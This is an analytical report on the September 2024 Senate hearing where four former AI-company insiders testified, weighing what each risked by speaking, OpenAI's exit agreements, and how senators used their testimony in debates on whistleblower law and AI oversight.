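# The 2024 Senate testimony of former AI company insiders, and what lawmakers made of its costs and content

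## The hearing, its witnesses and the question of cost or content

On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked at or governed large AI companies testified under oath to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. The hearing was titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was the ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. Senators Durbin, Kennedy, Klobuchar, Padilla and Blackburn also asked questions.

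The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The witnesses at the first, in May 2023, included Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Since then, Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted a framework for a federal AI law. It would license companies that develop high-risk AI, create an independent oversight body and make companies liable for harm their products cause. At a hearing, senators only take evidence and put their own remarks on the record, and what they hear may or may not end up in a bill.

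Some of the four witnesses had lost jobs or risked money before they testified. A lawmaker can cite what such witnesses said, or what they lost or risked by saying it. The two are easy to confuse, but they support different conclusions.

### Four witnesses, three companies

From 2021 until November 2023, Helen Toner sat on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI. She was never on the company's staff and worked full-time at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre she helped found in 2019. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told the senators that her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

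William Saunders was the only former OpenAI employee on the panel. He worked there for three years as a researcher on keeping advanced AI systems under human control, and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said he resigned because he had lost faith in the company to make responsible decisions by itself about artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

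Margaret Mitchell joined Google in 2016, started the team she named Ethical AI, and worked with colleagues there on "model cards", short documents that set out what an AI model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. The hearing's official page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists her under her old Google title, though she was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, an AI start-up.

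David Evan Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams that dealt with election interference and responsible AI. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), he pointed out that neither team still existed. By then he was teaching at the University of California, Berkeley, and advising legislators.

Only two of the four witnesses came from OpenAI, and one of those two had served on its board but had not worked for it. The witnesses differed considerably in what they had experienced and what they knew. The panel is easily mistaken for a group of OpenAI defectors because the disputes there were the best known at the time.

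Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked Congress to strengthen whistleblower protection, and all three wanted companies to disclose more about how they build and test their systems. Harris's opening statement focused instead on making companies liable for their products and on identifying AI-generated content with labels that are hard to remove.

### Three ways to use a witness

Suppose a former employee of an AI company loses a large sum of money after criticising its safety testing, then describes that testing to a committee. A legislator can use this in at least three ways.

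A senator can treat what a witness gave up as a reason to believe the witness. To take an invented example, she might say, "He walked away from a fortune to tell us this, so I believe him when he says the testing was rushed." This reasoning relies on what economists call a costly signal, an act that is informative because someone who did not mean it would be less likely to do it.

She can cite the cost to the witness as evidence of a gap in the law. In another invented example, she might say, "He warned of a danger, the company took his shares, and no statute gave him a remedy, so we need to write one." Whether he was right about the testing hardly matters to this argument. It would hold even if the model turned out to be perfectly safe, provided that he had raised the concern honestly and the law had left him unprotected.

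A lawmaker can instead use the content of the testimony, citing what the witness reported or recommended. For example, she could say, "The witness told us that the safety team had one week to test the model, so this bill sets a minimum testing period." Her argument doesn't depend on the fortune the witness lost by speaking.

These arguments differ in what would defeat them. The credential fails if the witness stood to gain by speaking, say from a book contract or a job with a competitor. The argument from a legal gap fails if an existing law already covered the case, or if the loss had some other cause. The argument from content fails if the facts are wrong or the remedy would not work.

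Saunders told the senators he thought it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years. If he gave something up because of that belief, his sacrifice is good evidence that he held it, but very little evidence that the forecast was sound, since people also make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be false.

A legislator might consider the cost to a witness of testifying mostly because some content is hard to check from outside. Saunders testified that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Few people outside the company could confirm that, so senators had to rely heavily on their judgment of Saunders himself. When Blumenthal asked Toner what lay behind her remark about guardrails, she cited incidents already in the press, including Microsoft's release of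 GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). A senator's staff could look that up, so Toner's own history mattered less.

Real remarks are often harder to classify than the invented ones. Praising a witness's courage implies that the witness lost something by speaking, but unless the speaker says what was lost, the praise is only a weak appeal to that loss as a credential. Calling someone an insider or an expert appeals instead to access or training, which a person can have without having lost anything. Blumenthal's office used this second kind of credential in its notice, which promised "experts' firsthand experience in the industry" and gave the witnesses' job titles but did not say how any of them had left. Saying that a witness has no financial stake in a company is different again, because it means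 the witness has nothing to gain, which doesn't show that they lost anything.

Whistleblower protection needs particular care because witnesses may be testifying about their own experience. A senator might back a whistleblower clause because three witnesses recommended it, which relies on the content of their testimony, or because of what happened to one of them, which treats the cost to that witness as evidence. The clause could be the same in either case, so only the reasons given for it would show which the senator relied on.

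### Contracts, shares and whistleblower law

The costs at issue arose largely from contracts. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract in which a person promises not to criticise a company. A confidentiality agreement covers only secrets, so a former employee can still give an opinion based on public facts, but a non-disparagement agreement can forbid that opinion too. At the hearing, Toner told Hawley that she would answer only as far as she could without breaching her confidentiality obligations.

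Vested equity is a share in a company that an employee has already earned. Technology companies commonly pay part of a salary in equity that vests over several years. An employee granted 400 shares in equal yearly parts over four years, who leaves after three, has earned 300 and gives up the last 100. If the company can cancel the 300 earned shares or stop the holder from selling them, it still has leverage over former employees. In a young company whose value has risen quickly, the shares may be worth more than everything else the person owns.

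The two devices become powerful when combined, because people must then keep quiet to keep their shares. In June 2024, a group of current and former AI company employees objected to this in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked companies not to enforce any ban on criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit". They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and six withheld their names. Saunders signed under his own name and attached the letter to his Senate testimony. None of the other three witnesses signed it.

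Whistleblower protection laws prohibit punishing or silencing people who report specified kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Any such law has to define who may report, what they may report, to whom, and what the employer may not do in response. A person whose case falls outside any one of these definitions may have no protection.

For AI, the main problem is which disclosures whistleblower law protects. The Right to Warn letter argued that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who discovers that her employer is dumping toxic waste can usually report a crime, but one who discovers that her employer skipped a safety test it had publicly promised to run may have nothing illegal to report, however serious the danger. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, by a researcher at Princeton University's Center for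 Information Technology Policy who attended the hearing, similarly concludes that protections written for a particular industry matter most while regulation lags behind that industry. But a law that protects reports of danger as well as reports of crime must specify how much danger is enough, and if it is vague, employers and employees will be unsure which reports it protects.

A committee analysis is a report on a bill that staff of a California legislative committee write before a hearing. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines it as an explanation of how the bill would change current law, sometimes with a list of the main supporters and opponents. Staff may also argue for the bill. These analyses are useful here because they give members written reasons before a vote. However, a member can vote for a bill without sharing the staff's reasons or having read the analysis.

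### The order of events

Two California bills come up repeatedly in connection with the hearing, both written by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047 was a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and SB 53 is the narrower law that followed in 2025. Harris told the subcommittee about two other California bills, on election deepfakes, that he had helped craft. The dates of the votes on SB 1047 and of its veto come from Tech Policy Press's bill tracker.

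- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman as chief executive. He returns within days, and Toner leaves the board.
- **February 2024:** Saunders resigns from OpenAI.
- **4 June 2024:** The Right to Warn letter appears.
- **28 and 29 August 2024:** SB 1047 passes the California Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and then the state Senate by 30 to 9.
- **17 September 2024:** Toner, Saunders, Mitchell and Harris testify in Washington.
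- **29 September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.

The witnesses testified twelve days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, too late to influence the bill's whistleblower clauses. Staff had already described such a clause three months earlier, in the committee analysis of 18 June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). It barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to report violations to the state's Attorney General, and from retaliating against them. The wording changed over the summer but was final by 3 September, the date of the last version in LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and the bill reached the governor's desk on 9 September. Newsom could sign or veto the bill but not rewrite it, so his decision was the only open question about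 it by the time of the hearing.

Saunders may still have influenced the bill, but if so, he did it through letters he signed before he testified to Blumenthal and Hawley. Staff opened the June analysis with three paragraphs of the Right to Warn letter, which he had signed. They misdated it to 2 June and described the signatories as OpenAI employees, overlooking the two from Google DeepMind. On 23 August, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) wrote a letter urging the legislature and Newsom to make SB 1047 law. Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI and signed the June letter.

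By contrast, Wiener introduced SB 53 about four months after the hearing, so he and his colleagues could have drawn on the testimony. The timing is not evidence that they did. To find out, one has to look at the reasons California's legislators and their staff gave in writing, and whether those reasons mention the hearing.

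## What each witness had given up or risked

The four witnesses left their positions under very different circumstances. Saunders resigned, Google dismissed Mitchell, and Toner left OpenAI's board under the deal that brought Altman back as chief executive. Harris left Meta but gave no reason in his testimony. Only Saunders is known to have risked losing money he had already earned.

### Saunders and OpenAI's exit agreement

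Saunders gave up his salary and any unvested equity when he resigned on 15 February 2024. The bigger worry was his vested equity. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which entitle the holder to part of the company's future profits. These units don't trade on any public market, and former employees could sell them only at sales that OpenAI organised, usually once a year. The company could therefore stop someone from selling by excluding them from a sale.

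Someone leaving OpenAI went through roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI sent the employee termination papers that included a "general release". The term normally means a promise not to sue over past disputes. This one also contained a non-disparagement agreement and a duty to keep the release itself secret.
2. The employee had to decide quickly. The contract gave people sixty days, but in two cases that the news site Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.
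3. An employee who signed kept the vested units, but could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of his or her life, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed.
4. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of the vested units.

Vox disclosed the core of this on 17 May 2024, and the programmer Willison (2024) reprinted the passage on his blog the same day. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on an online forum, traces the practice back to at least 2017 and describes a further risk for those who signed. Signing protected their equity but made them personally liable, without limit, for financial or reputational harm they later caused the company, which put their other assets at some risk.

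The secrecy clause made the arrangement hard to detect, because a former employee who was keeping quiet under contract looked just like one with no complaints. Saunders mentioned his resignation on an internet forum in the spring of 2024 without giving a reason, and when a reader asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment".

Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reported that Altman first responded to the disclosure on 18 May, saying that OpenAI had never used the provision and that he had not known about it. Four days later, Vox published leaked company documents that gave OpenAI its power over former employees' equity. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed them. The signatures don't prove that Altman had read the clause, but they make it hard to blame junior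 legal staff for it.

On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing "a majority" of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee.

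Vox found that most former employees gave in to OpenAI's threat to cancel their units, so the company had no need to carry it out against them. OpenAI may well be right that it never cancelled anyone's units, but that is weak evidence of how much the threat mattered. According to Vox, as quoted by Pixel Envy, one former employee who didn't give in hired a lawyer, and the company then stopped talking about cancelling his equity and pressured him in a different way. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes the alternative threat as making the units unsellable.

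The letter of 23 May dealt with the cancellation of units, but former employees could keep their units and still be barred from selling them. They worried about this for some weeks. CNBC reported that summer that OpenAI had changed its rules to treat current and former employees alike in future sales. By August, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong was saying that the company had removed the non-disparagement terms for people who left, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported. Another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that company policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies. Some former employees were not reassured, and in July a group of them asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements.

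In June 2024, Saunders told TIME magazine that he had signed the exit agreement and that, by speaking out, he might lose access to vested equity worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, his former colleague, had refused to sign. Saunders signed when the threat to cancel equity was fully in force, and he kept quiet in public while it lasted. He spoke to TIME about two weeks after OpenAI had promised in writing not to cancel anyone's equity units.

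Saunders still had reasons to be nervous in June. OpenAI had promised not to cancel the units, but it had also written the contract, and it made the promise after bad publicity, which fades. It also still controlled the sales. By September, when he described the agreement to the senators under oath, OpenAI had changed the rules of the sales, and there is no sign that he had lost any vested equity. Saying that he "risked millions to testify" in September therefore overstates the evidence.

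He had already resigned, by choice, so that loss is more certain. He told the subcommittee that he put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, and that he did not feel comfortable working for an organisation that would not take it seriously. A researcher with his experience could probably find other well-paid work, so what he gave up was the difference between the job he left and the next best one. He has not put a figure on that difference.

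### Toner and the board seat

In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and within five days of the vote the company agreed to take Altman back. Toner resigned from the board as part of that agreement.

Helen Toner lost influence when she left OpenAI's board, including her vote over the leadership of one of the most important companies in the field. She also took a lot of public blame for Sam Altman's dismissal, which most employees opposed. OpenAI said at the time that its independent directors held no equity, so she had none to lose under the exit agreement, and she already had a full-time job at Georgetown.

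It is harder to say whether she chose this loss. Nobody forced her to vote against Altman, and she must have known that trying to remove a popular chief executive could end badly for her. But she presumably hoped to win, so her vote shows some willingness to risk the loss, not that she would have accepted it if it had been certain.

Before the vote, Altman had also complained to Toner that a research paper she co-wrote that autumn could harm OpenAI. The paper, which was about costly signals, used AI companies as examples and was more favorable to OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which had delayed the release of a chatbot, than to OpenAI.

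OpenAI disputes that Altman's dismissal was about safety. In May 2024, after Toner had described her reasons on a podcast, the board's new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the decision and found that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Toner's position is that the board could not do its job because it could not trust what Altman told it, including about safety processes. Both accounts can be partly true, since a board that distrusts its chief executive's information has an oversight problem whether or not any particular product is dangerous. Still, a senator who says Toner lost her seat for giving a safety warning is taking her side in an unresolved dispute.

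Her remaining exposure in September 2024 was her duty of confidentiality. She kept to the rules and to incidents already in the press. When she described how a safety team might first see a product a couple of weeks before its launch, she added that she was not referring to any specific incident at OpenAI, according to Hendrix's transcript. Breaching confidentiality in front of the subcommittee would have been a large and visible legal risk. She sensibly avoided it, and although the senators got less information as a result, she lost nothing as far as anyone can see.

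### Mitchell and the dismissal from Google

Mitchell's loss was the earliest of the four and is the easiest to establish. Google dismissed her in February 2021, three and a half years before the hearing.

The dispute began with a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the risks of ever larger language models. Mitchell wrote it with Timnit Gebru, her co-lead on the Ethical AI team, and others. Google's managers wanted the company's employees to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Gebru objected, and her employment ended in December 2020. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. In January 2021, Google locked Mitchell out of her work accounts, and about five weeks later it dismissed her.

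Google said it fired Mitchell because a review had found several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell had reportedly been using a program to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had tried to raise concerns about racial and gender inequity and speak up about Gebru's firing.

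These accounts conflict more about motive than about events. An employee collecting evidence of mistreatment might well copy documents against her employer's rules, and the employer might then enforce those rules more strictly than usual. The public statements don't show whether Google would have dismissed someone else for the same conduct. The Markup reports that the company fired both leaders of the team, and that Google employees then called for better protection of whistleblowers in AI.

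Mitchell mentioned none of this in her opening statement. She described co-writing the paper, which she called "now famous", and then went straight to her later work and her job at Hugging Face. Anyone who heard only that statement would have thought she had simply changed jobs.

### Harris and the departure from Meta

There is much less to report about Harris. In a mid-2024 interview on "The Data Diva" Talks Privacy Podcast, he said he had joined Facebook because he thought decisions made inside the company might determine the future of democracy. He studied election interference in countries that Facebook considered too dangerous to send staff to, and later managed researchers on the Responsible AI team. By the time of the interview he had been out of the company for "about a year and a half", which puts his departure around the start of 2023. He did not say in the interview or in his written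 testimony whether he had resigned or been laid off.

Harris had been gone for most of a year when Meta split up what remained of his former team, Responsible AI, in November 2023. The split therefore cannot have ended his job there, and it isn't evidence either way on whether he left in protest. Meta had earlier merged the team with another group, Social Impact, and then cut staff until about 25 people were left, according to Benzinga, which cited reporting by Insider. After the split, some members moved to the team building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development* reprinted a Meta spokesperson's statement that the company would continue to "prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development".

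Soon afterwards, in June 2023, he criticised Meta in an article in *The Guardian*. It warned that people could run the company's LLaMA language model without any safety systems, as CITRIS, a University of California research institute, noted at the time. So either he had not signed a promise like OpenAI's or he was not much afraid of breaking it. He seems to have been careful about secrets, though. On the podcast he said he could talk a little more freely about his old work because Frances Haugen, a colleague on the same team, had leaked thousands of internal documents.

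A senator who wanted to cite a sacrifice by Harris would have had to guess at one, though this does not make him a worse witness.

### Chosen and imposed costs

A cost works as a credential only if the witness chose to pay it. Suppose a former employee holds equity worth £2 million and thinks there is an even chance of losing it if she criticises her old company. If she speaks anyway, and weighs risks by their average outcome, then speaking must be worth at least £1 million to her:

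value of speaking ≥ probability of loss × size of loss

Few people would give up that much money to say something they didn't believe. But if the company has promised to leave her equity alone, and she thinks there is only a 5% chance that it will break its word, her decision to speak shows only that speaking is worth at least £100,000 to her. That makes it weaker evidence of what she believes, even though the equity is worth as much as before.

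Saunders could have lost the millions of dollars mentioned in his TIME interview, but outsiders don't know how likely he thought that was. The likelihood fell in May and probably fell again when OpenAI changed its rules on share sales, so the risk he took by testifying was a good deal smaller than the full amount.

Unlike a resignation, a dismissal is the employer's decision. Google's firing of Mitchell therefore shows what she was willing to lose only if she saw it coming and carried on anyway. That is plausible, since she had just watched Gebru lose her job in the same dispute. But Google's stated reason was about documents, and Mitchell may not have expected her search to end her career there.

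A loss the witness didn't choose can also count against them, because people who have lost a job or a boardroom fight may hold a grudge. A hostile senator could have suggested that Mitchell or Toner wanted revenge. This objection is weaker against Saunders, who chose to leave, though people who resign can be resentful too.

A lawmaker who wants to show a gap in the law would rank these sacrifices and risks differently, because laws against retaliation restrain employers and the relevant harms are therefore the ones employers impose. Saunders's resignation is poor evidence of a gap, since a whistleblower statute couldn't sensibly prevent people from choosing to quit. OpenAI's contract is much better evidence, even if the company never cancelled anyone's equity units, because employees had to decide whether to speak while the threat was in force. Mitchell's dismissal would also be good evidence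 if her account of the reason is right.

Mitchell and Harris may also have given something up by choosing to work on safety and ethics, regardless of how they left their companies. Mitchell told the senators that people in this work are promoted more slowly than their peers because they can't take credit for a scandal that never happened. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided teams like his for that reason. If they are right, both had given up a modest amount of pay and influence for years, which is evidence that they cared about the subject.

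The table sets out the position of each witness on the day of the hearing.

| Witness | Lost or at risk | Chosen or imposed | Position by September 2024 | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders | His job at OpenAI; vested equity he put at millions of dollars | He chose to resign and to speak; OpenAI imposed the threat to his equity | Job given up in February 2024; no sign that he had lost vested equity | It had never cancelled vested units and had released most former staff from non-disparagement |
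| Toner | Her seat on OpenAI's board; no equity | Mostly imposed, after a vote that she chose to cast | Seat lost in November 2023; confidentiality duties still in force | A review found that the board had not dismissed Altman over safety concerns |
| Mitchell | Her job at Google | Imposed, though she may have seen the risk | Job lost in February 2021 | She had broken its code of conduct and security policies |
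| Harris | His job at Meta | Unknown | He had left around the start of 2023 | It would keep investing in responsible AI (a comment on his old team, not on him) |

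## How senators presented the witnesses and which claims they took up

A week before the hearing, Axios' *Former OpenAI, Meta staff to testify on Capitol Hill* (2024) noted that some former tech employees had reportedly faced "highly restrictive exit documents". Senators therefore had material for discussing what the four witnesses had risked or lost by speaking, but they said little about it. They thanked the witnesses warmly and spent most of the afternoon on policy, including their own bills.

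The exact wording of their remarks is slightly uncertain. Hendrix's transcript is lightly edited and has some obvious errors, such as "San Altman" for the head of OpenAI and "4.0 model" for the company's GPT-4o. It also differs slightly from reporters' quotations. In the transcript, Toner says companies "are building AGI as an entirely serious goal", while TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* has "are treating building AGI". The meaning is the same in both, so the likely errors are small.

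### Courage, disinterest and access

Blumenthal opened by calling the witnesses "experts of conscience and conviction". After introducing each of them, he also called them "insiders who have the courage to come forward", a point he credited to Hawley.

Hawley thanked the witnesses for being willing to speak up, but his main point was that they didn't have quite the same vested interest in painting a rosy picture as the executives who came before the subcommittee. Those executives, he said, always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying".

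Within a few minutes, Blumenthal conflated courage with disinterest, which is easy to do. Praise for courage implies a loss, but a professor who had never risked any money could pass Hawley's test of disinterest. Hawley was comparing the witnesses with chief executives, and the comparison would have held even if all four had left their companies on good terms.

Hawley's argument fits some of the four witnesses better than others. Saunders may still have held OpenAI equity in September 2024. If so, he had a financial interest in presenting a rosy picture and testified against that interest, which makes him more believable than Hawley's argument would. Mitchell testified in a personal capacity, but she worked for Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts models and datasets for other people to download. Late in the hearing, Harris said that Hugging Face was still hosting copies of Stable Diffusion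 1.5, an image generator whose training data included thousands of images of child sexual abuse. The company Runway had already taken down its own copy. Mitchell replied that she hadn't known and offered to follow up with him. Hawley's claim is still fair, because he said only that the witnesses didn't have "quite" the same interest as the executives.

The senators most often cited the witnesses' access to AI companies. Blumenthal told the witnesses that they "saw firsthand how those companies dealt with safety issues", and he repeated the point in his closing remarks. Hawley said that the hearing would start to test the executives' promises because the witnesses had been inside the companies. Blumenthal overstated their experience slightly when he said that all of them had been involved in developing AI, since Toner had overseen OpenAI from its board and had never built anything there. Kennedy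 instead praised the witnesses' intelligence. He called them "extraordinarily bright" and said that the American people didn't understand what they were talking about and that he often didn't either.

### Why the witnesses left, according to two senators

About halfway through the hearing, Blumenthal said that all of the witnesses had left AI companies "based on concerns about commitment to safety". The evidence supports this for Saunders, who said under oath that it was why he resigned. Mitchell's dispute with Google began with a paper on the risks of language models, so it involved safety in a broad sense, but Google fired her; she did not resign. Toner gave up her board seat as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and Harris has not said why he left Meta.

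None of the witnesses corrected Blumenthal, the chairman, but he gave them little chance to, because he immediately read out a post by Jan Leike. Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and had left for its rival Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI was not on course to solve problems such as security and monitoring in time for its next models. Blumenthal asked whether the witnesses agreed.

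Saunders, who had worked under Leike, said that OpenAI was not ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons. The company would first have to prevent anyone from stealing such a model, and then find a way to release it for ordinary uses even though users could still get around the safety rules of every existing system. Mitchell also agreed with Leike, though she didn't mention how her own job had ended. She said that companies like having safety teams to tell senators about, but usually exclude them when making critical decisions.

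The mistake matters because four resignations over the same worry, at three companies, would be good evidence that the worry was widespread in the industry, and one resignation is much weaker evidence. But Blumenthal mainly used the departures to introduce a question about whether Leike was right, and the answers don't depend on how anyone left. Later he described the witnesses as people who had left companies "or disassociated yourself with them in one way or another", which is true of all four.

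Hawley made a smaller mistake about Toner. He understood that she had left the board partly because she felt she couldn't effectively oversee Altman and some of his safety decisions. That was why she had voted to dismiss him, and she would presumably have stayed if the vote had held. Toner didn't correct Hawley and answered his next question, about what Altman had told the board.

Later testimony supports the complaint itself. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and a California jury heard the case in spring 2026. Toner said in a video deposition that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Piedmont Exedra reported that Tasha McCauley, a fellow board member, described growing doubts about whether the board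 was meaningfully overseeing the company's for-profit arm.

Toner and McCauley were both on the board that fired Altman, so their agreement is unsurprising. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, is a more interesting witness because she helped get Altman reinstated, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) recounts from a Bloomberg report. Yet she testified that he had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she didn't believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). She now runs her own AI company, so she isn't neutral either. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit founding, so the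 verdict doesn't settle how candid Altman was with his directors.

### Launch dates and the India release

In her written statement, Toner argued that some companies set a launch date and have staff "cram" in what safety work they can beforehand, when they should base the date on a clear safety standard. She asked the senators to imagine someone planning rocket launches that way. Blumenthal singled out her sentence about fragile guardrails and asked what she meant.

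Her first example was Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India without the approval of the "deployment safety board", a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to coordinate safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models. The release came in the board's early days, when Microsoft was preparing a very big GPT-4 launch.

Answering Hawley a few minutes later, Toner called the India release a "breach by Microsoft". The episode is therefore good evidence that a company can ignore a voluntary check when a launch is at stake, but weaker evidence about how OpenAI behaved. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* nevertheless lists the release among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman. No senator asked Toner what the check would have covered or whether the release had harmed anyone.

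Toner's second example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event that the company knew might upstage it. She said people inside OpenAI had raised concerns that the company couldn't fully carry out its safety commitments. Toner had left the board by then, and she made clear that she was relying on public reports.

Hawley then read her a statement Altman had made to the subcommittee the year before, that OpenAI tests each new system extensively, brings in outside experts and improves the model before release. He asked her whether it was accurate.

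Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way. She said the important questions were how much testing is enough, who decides, and what incentives they face. Altman's statement would be true whether a safety team helped design a product from the start or got it a couple of weeks before the deadline with instructions to do its best. When Hawley pressed her on whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said that it depended entirely on how fast its research progressed, and that she had serious concerns if the company's boldest predictions were right.

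These answers were careful and less damaging to Altman than Hawley may have hoped. They were also some of the most useful testimony of the afternoon, because senators can use them to ask an executive next time when the safety team first sees a product and who can delay it.

Saunders gave a similar account from lower down in the company. He said OpenAI often told customers when a product would ship before deciding how much safety work to do. He also said it was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers, because it wanted to maintain what it called "research velocity". A board member and a researcher see different parts of a company, so their agreement makes the account somewhat more credible. But both were critics of OpenAI, and nobody from the company was there to answer them.

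### What Toner and Saunders wanted Congress to do

Toner read out a list of six policies, which her written statement explains in more detail:

1. Developers of high-stakes AI systems would have to disclose information about their training data, testing, risk management and internal use of the systems, and about incidents in the real world.
2. Federal agencies would fund research into how to measure what AI systems can do and how to make them safe.
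3. Independent auditors would check companies' claims, and a federal authority might license the auditors.
4. Employees would get clear legal channels for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law doesn't cover.
5. The government would hire technical staff more easily and give the relevant agencies enough money.
6. The law would make clear who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

She told the senators that these measures would in no way impede innovation. That is probably too strong, since audits and disclosures take up staff time and can delay a release. In writing, she had said more cautiously that targeted regulation doesn't have to slow innovation down. She also gave an example of regulation speeding it up, saying that banks developed better card security when American rules made them pay for credit card fraud.

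Hawley was more interested in Toner's argument about China. He said witnesses kept telling the subcommittee that Congress should do little or nothing, for fear of losing a race with China, and asked why she disagreed. Toner answered that China regulates its own AI companies quite heavily, is struggling to keep up with the United States, and has economic problems and limited access to advanced chips. She had studied Chinese AI for years at Georgetown, so on this point Hawley was relying mainly on her scholarship rather than her experience on OpenAI's board.

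Saunders wanted outside testing before and after release, with companies required to share the results, and an independent oversight body like the one in Blumenthal and Hawley's framework. He also said the government could keep regulation light by requiring companies to test for specific dangerous abilities and adding further requirements only for systems found to have them. Toner called such rules "if-then commitments" in her written statement and noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted voluntary versions. Saunders worried that, under voluntary commitments, a company might have invested billions of dollars in a system before tests revealed a problem, and no law would make it stop.

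### Weak security and the 10% forecast

Saunders's claim that OpenAI staff could have stolen GPT-4 was the most serious factual allegation of the hearing. He also warned that if a foreign government stole such a system before anyone understood the danger, both countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use it. The first panel quotation in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024) was his remark that security was not a priority at OpenAI while he was there.

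No senator asked him when the weaknesses had existed, whether OpenAI had fixed them, or whether anyone had ever used them. This was an odd omission, because questioning him under oath was one of the few ways to test the claim.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal invited the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people, and told them they didn't have to answer. Saunders estimated a 10% or greater chance that something catastrophically dangerous would exist in about three years, though he said it would probably take longer. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. The figure doesn't appear in his written statement, and he didn't explain how he arrived at it, so it is best read as an informed insider's rough judgement.

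The other witnesses gave the senators reasons to set the number aside. Harris said he couldn't decide what to make of predictions of human extinction, but that the computer scientists who feared it wanted much the same laws as he did, including licensing, liability and labels on AI-generated content. Mitchell said she didn't know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and that developers would do better to build systems for specific tasks. Blumenthal sided with Harris, saying the date wasn't that important because the abuses had already begun and the consequences of getting it wrong were so disastrous.

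That is a reasonable way to choose between laws, but a poor way to decide how urgent or strict they should be. A rule that takes four years to write will come too late if the danger is three years away, but not if it is fifteen. Toner's answer about whether OpenAI was doing enough depended on how soon the danger would arrive. Blumenthal himself had cited a prediction of one to three years in his opening statement as a reason to hurry.

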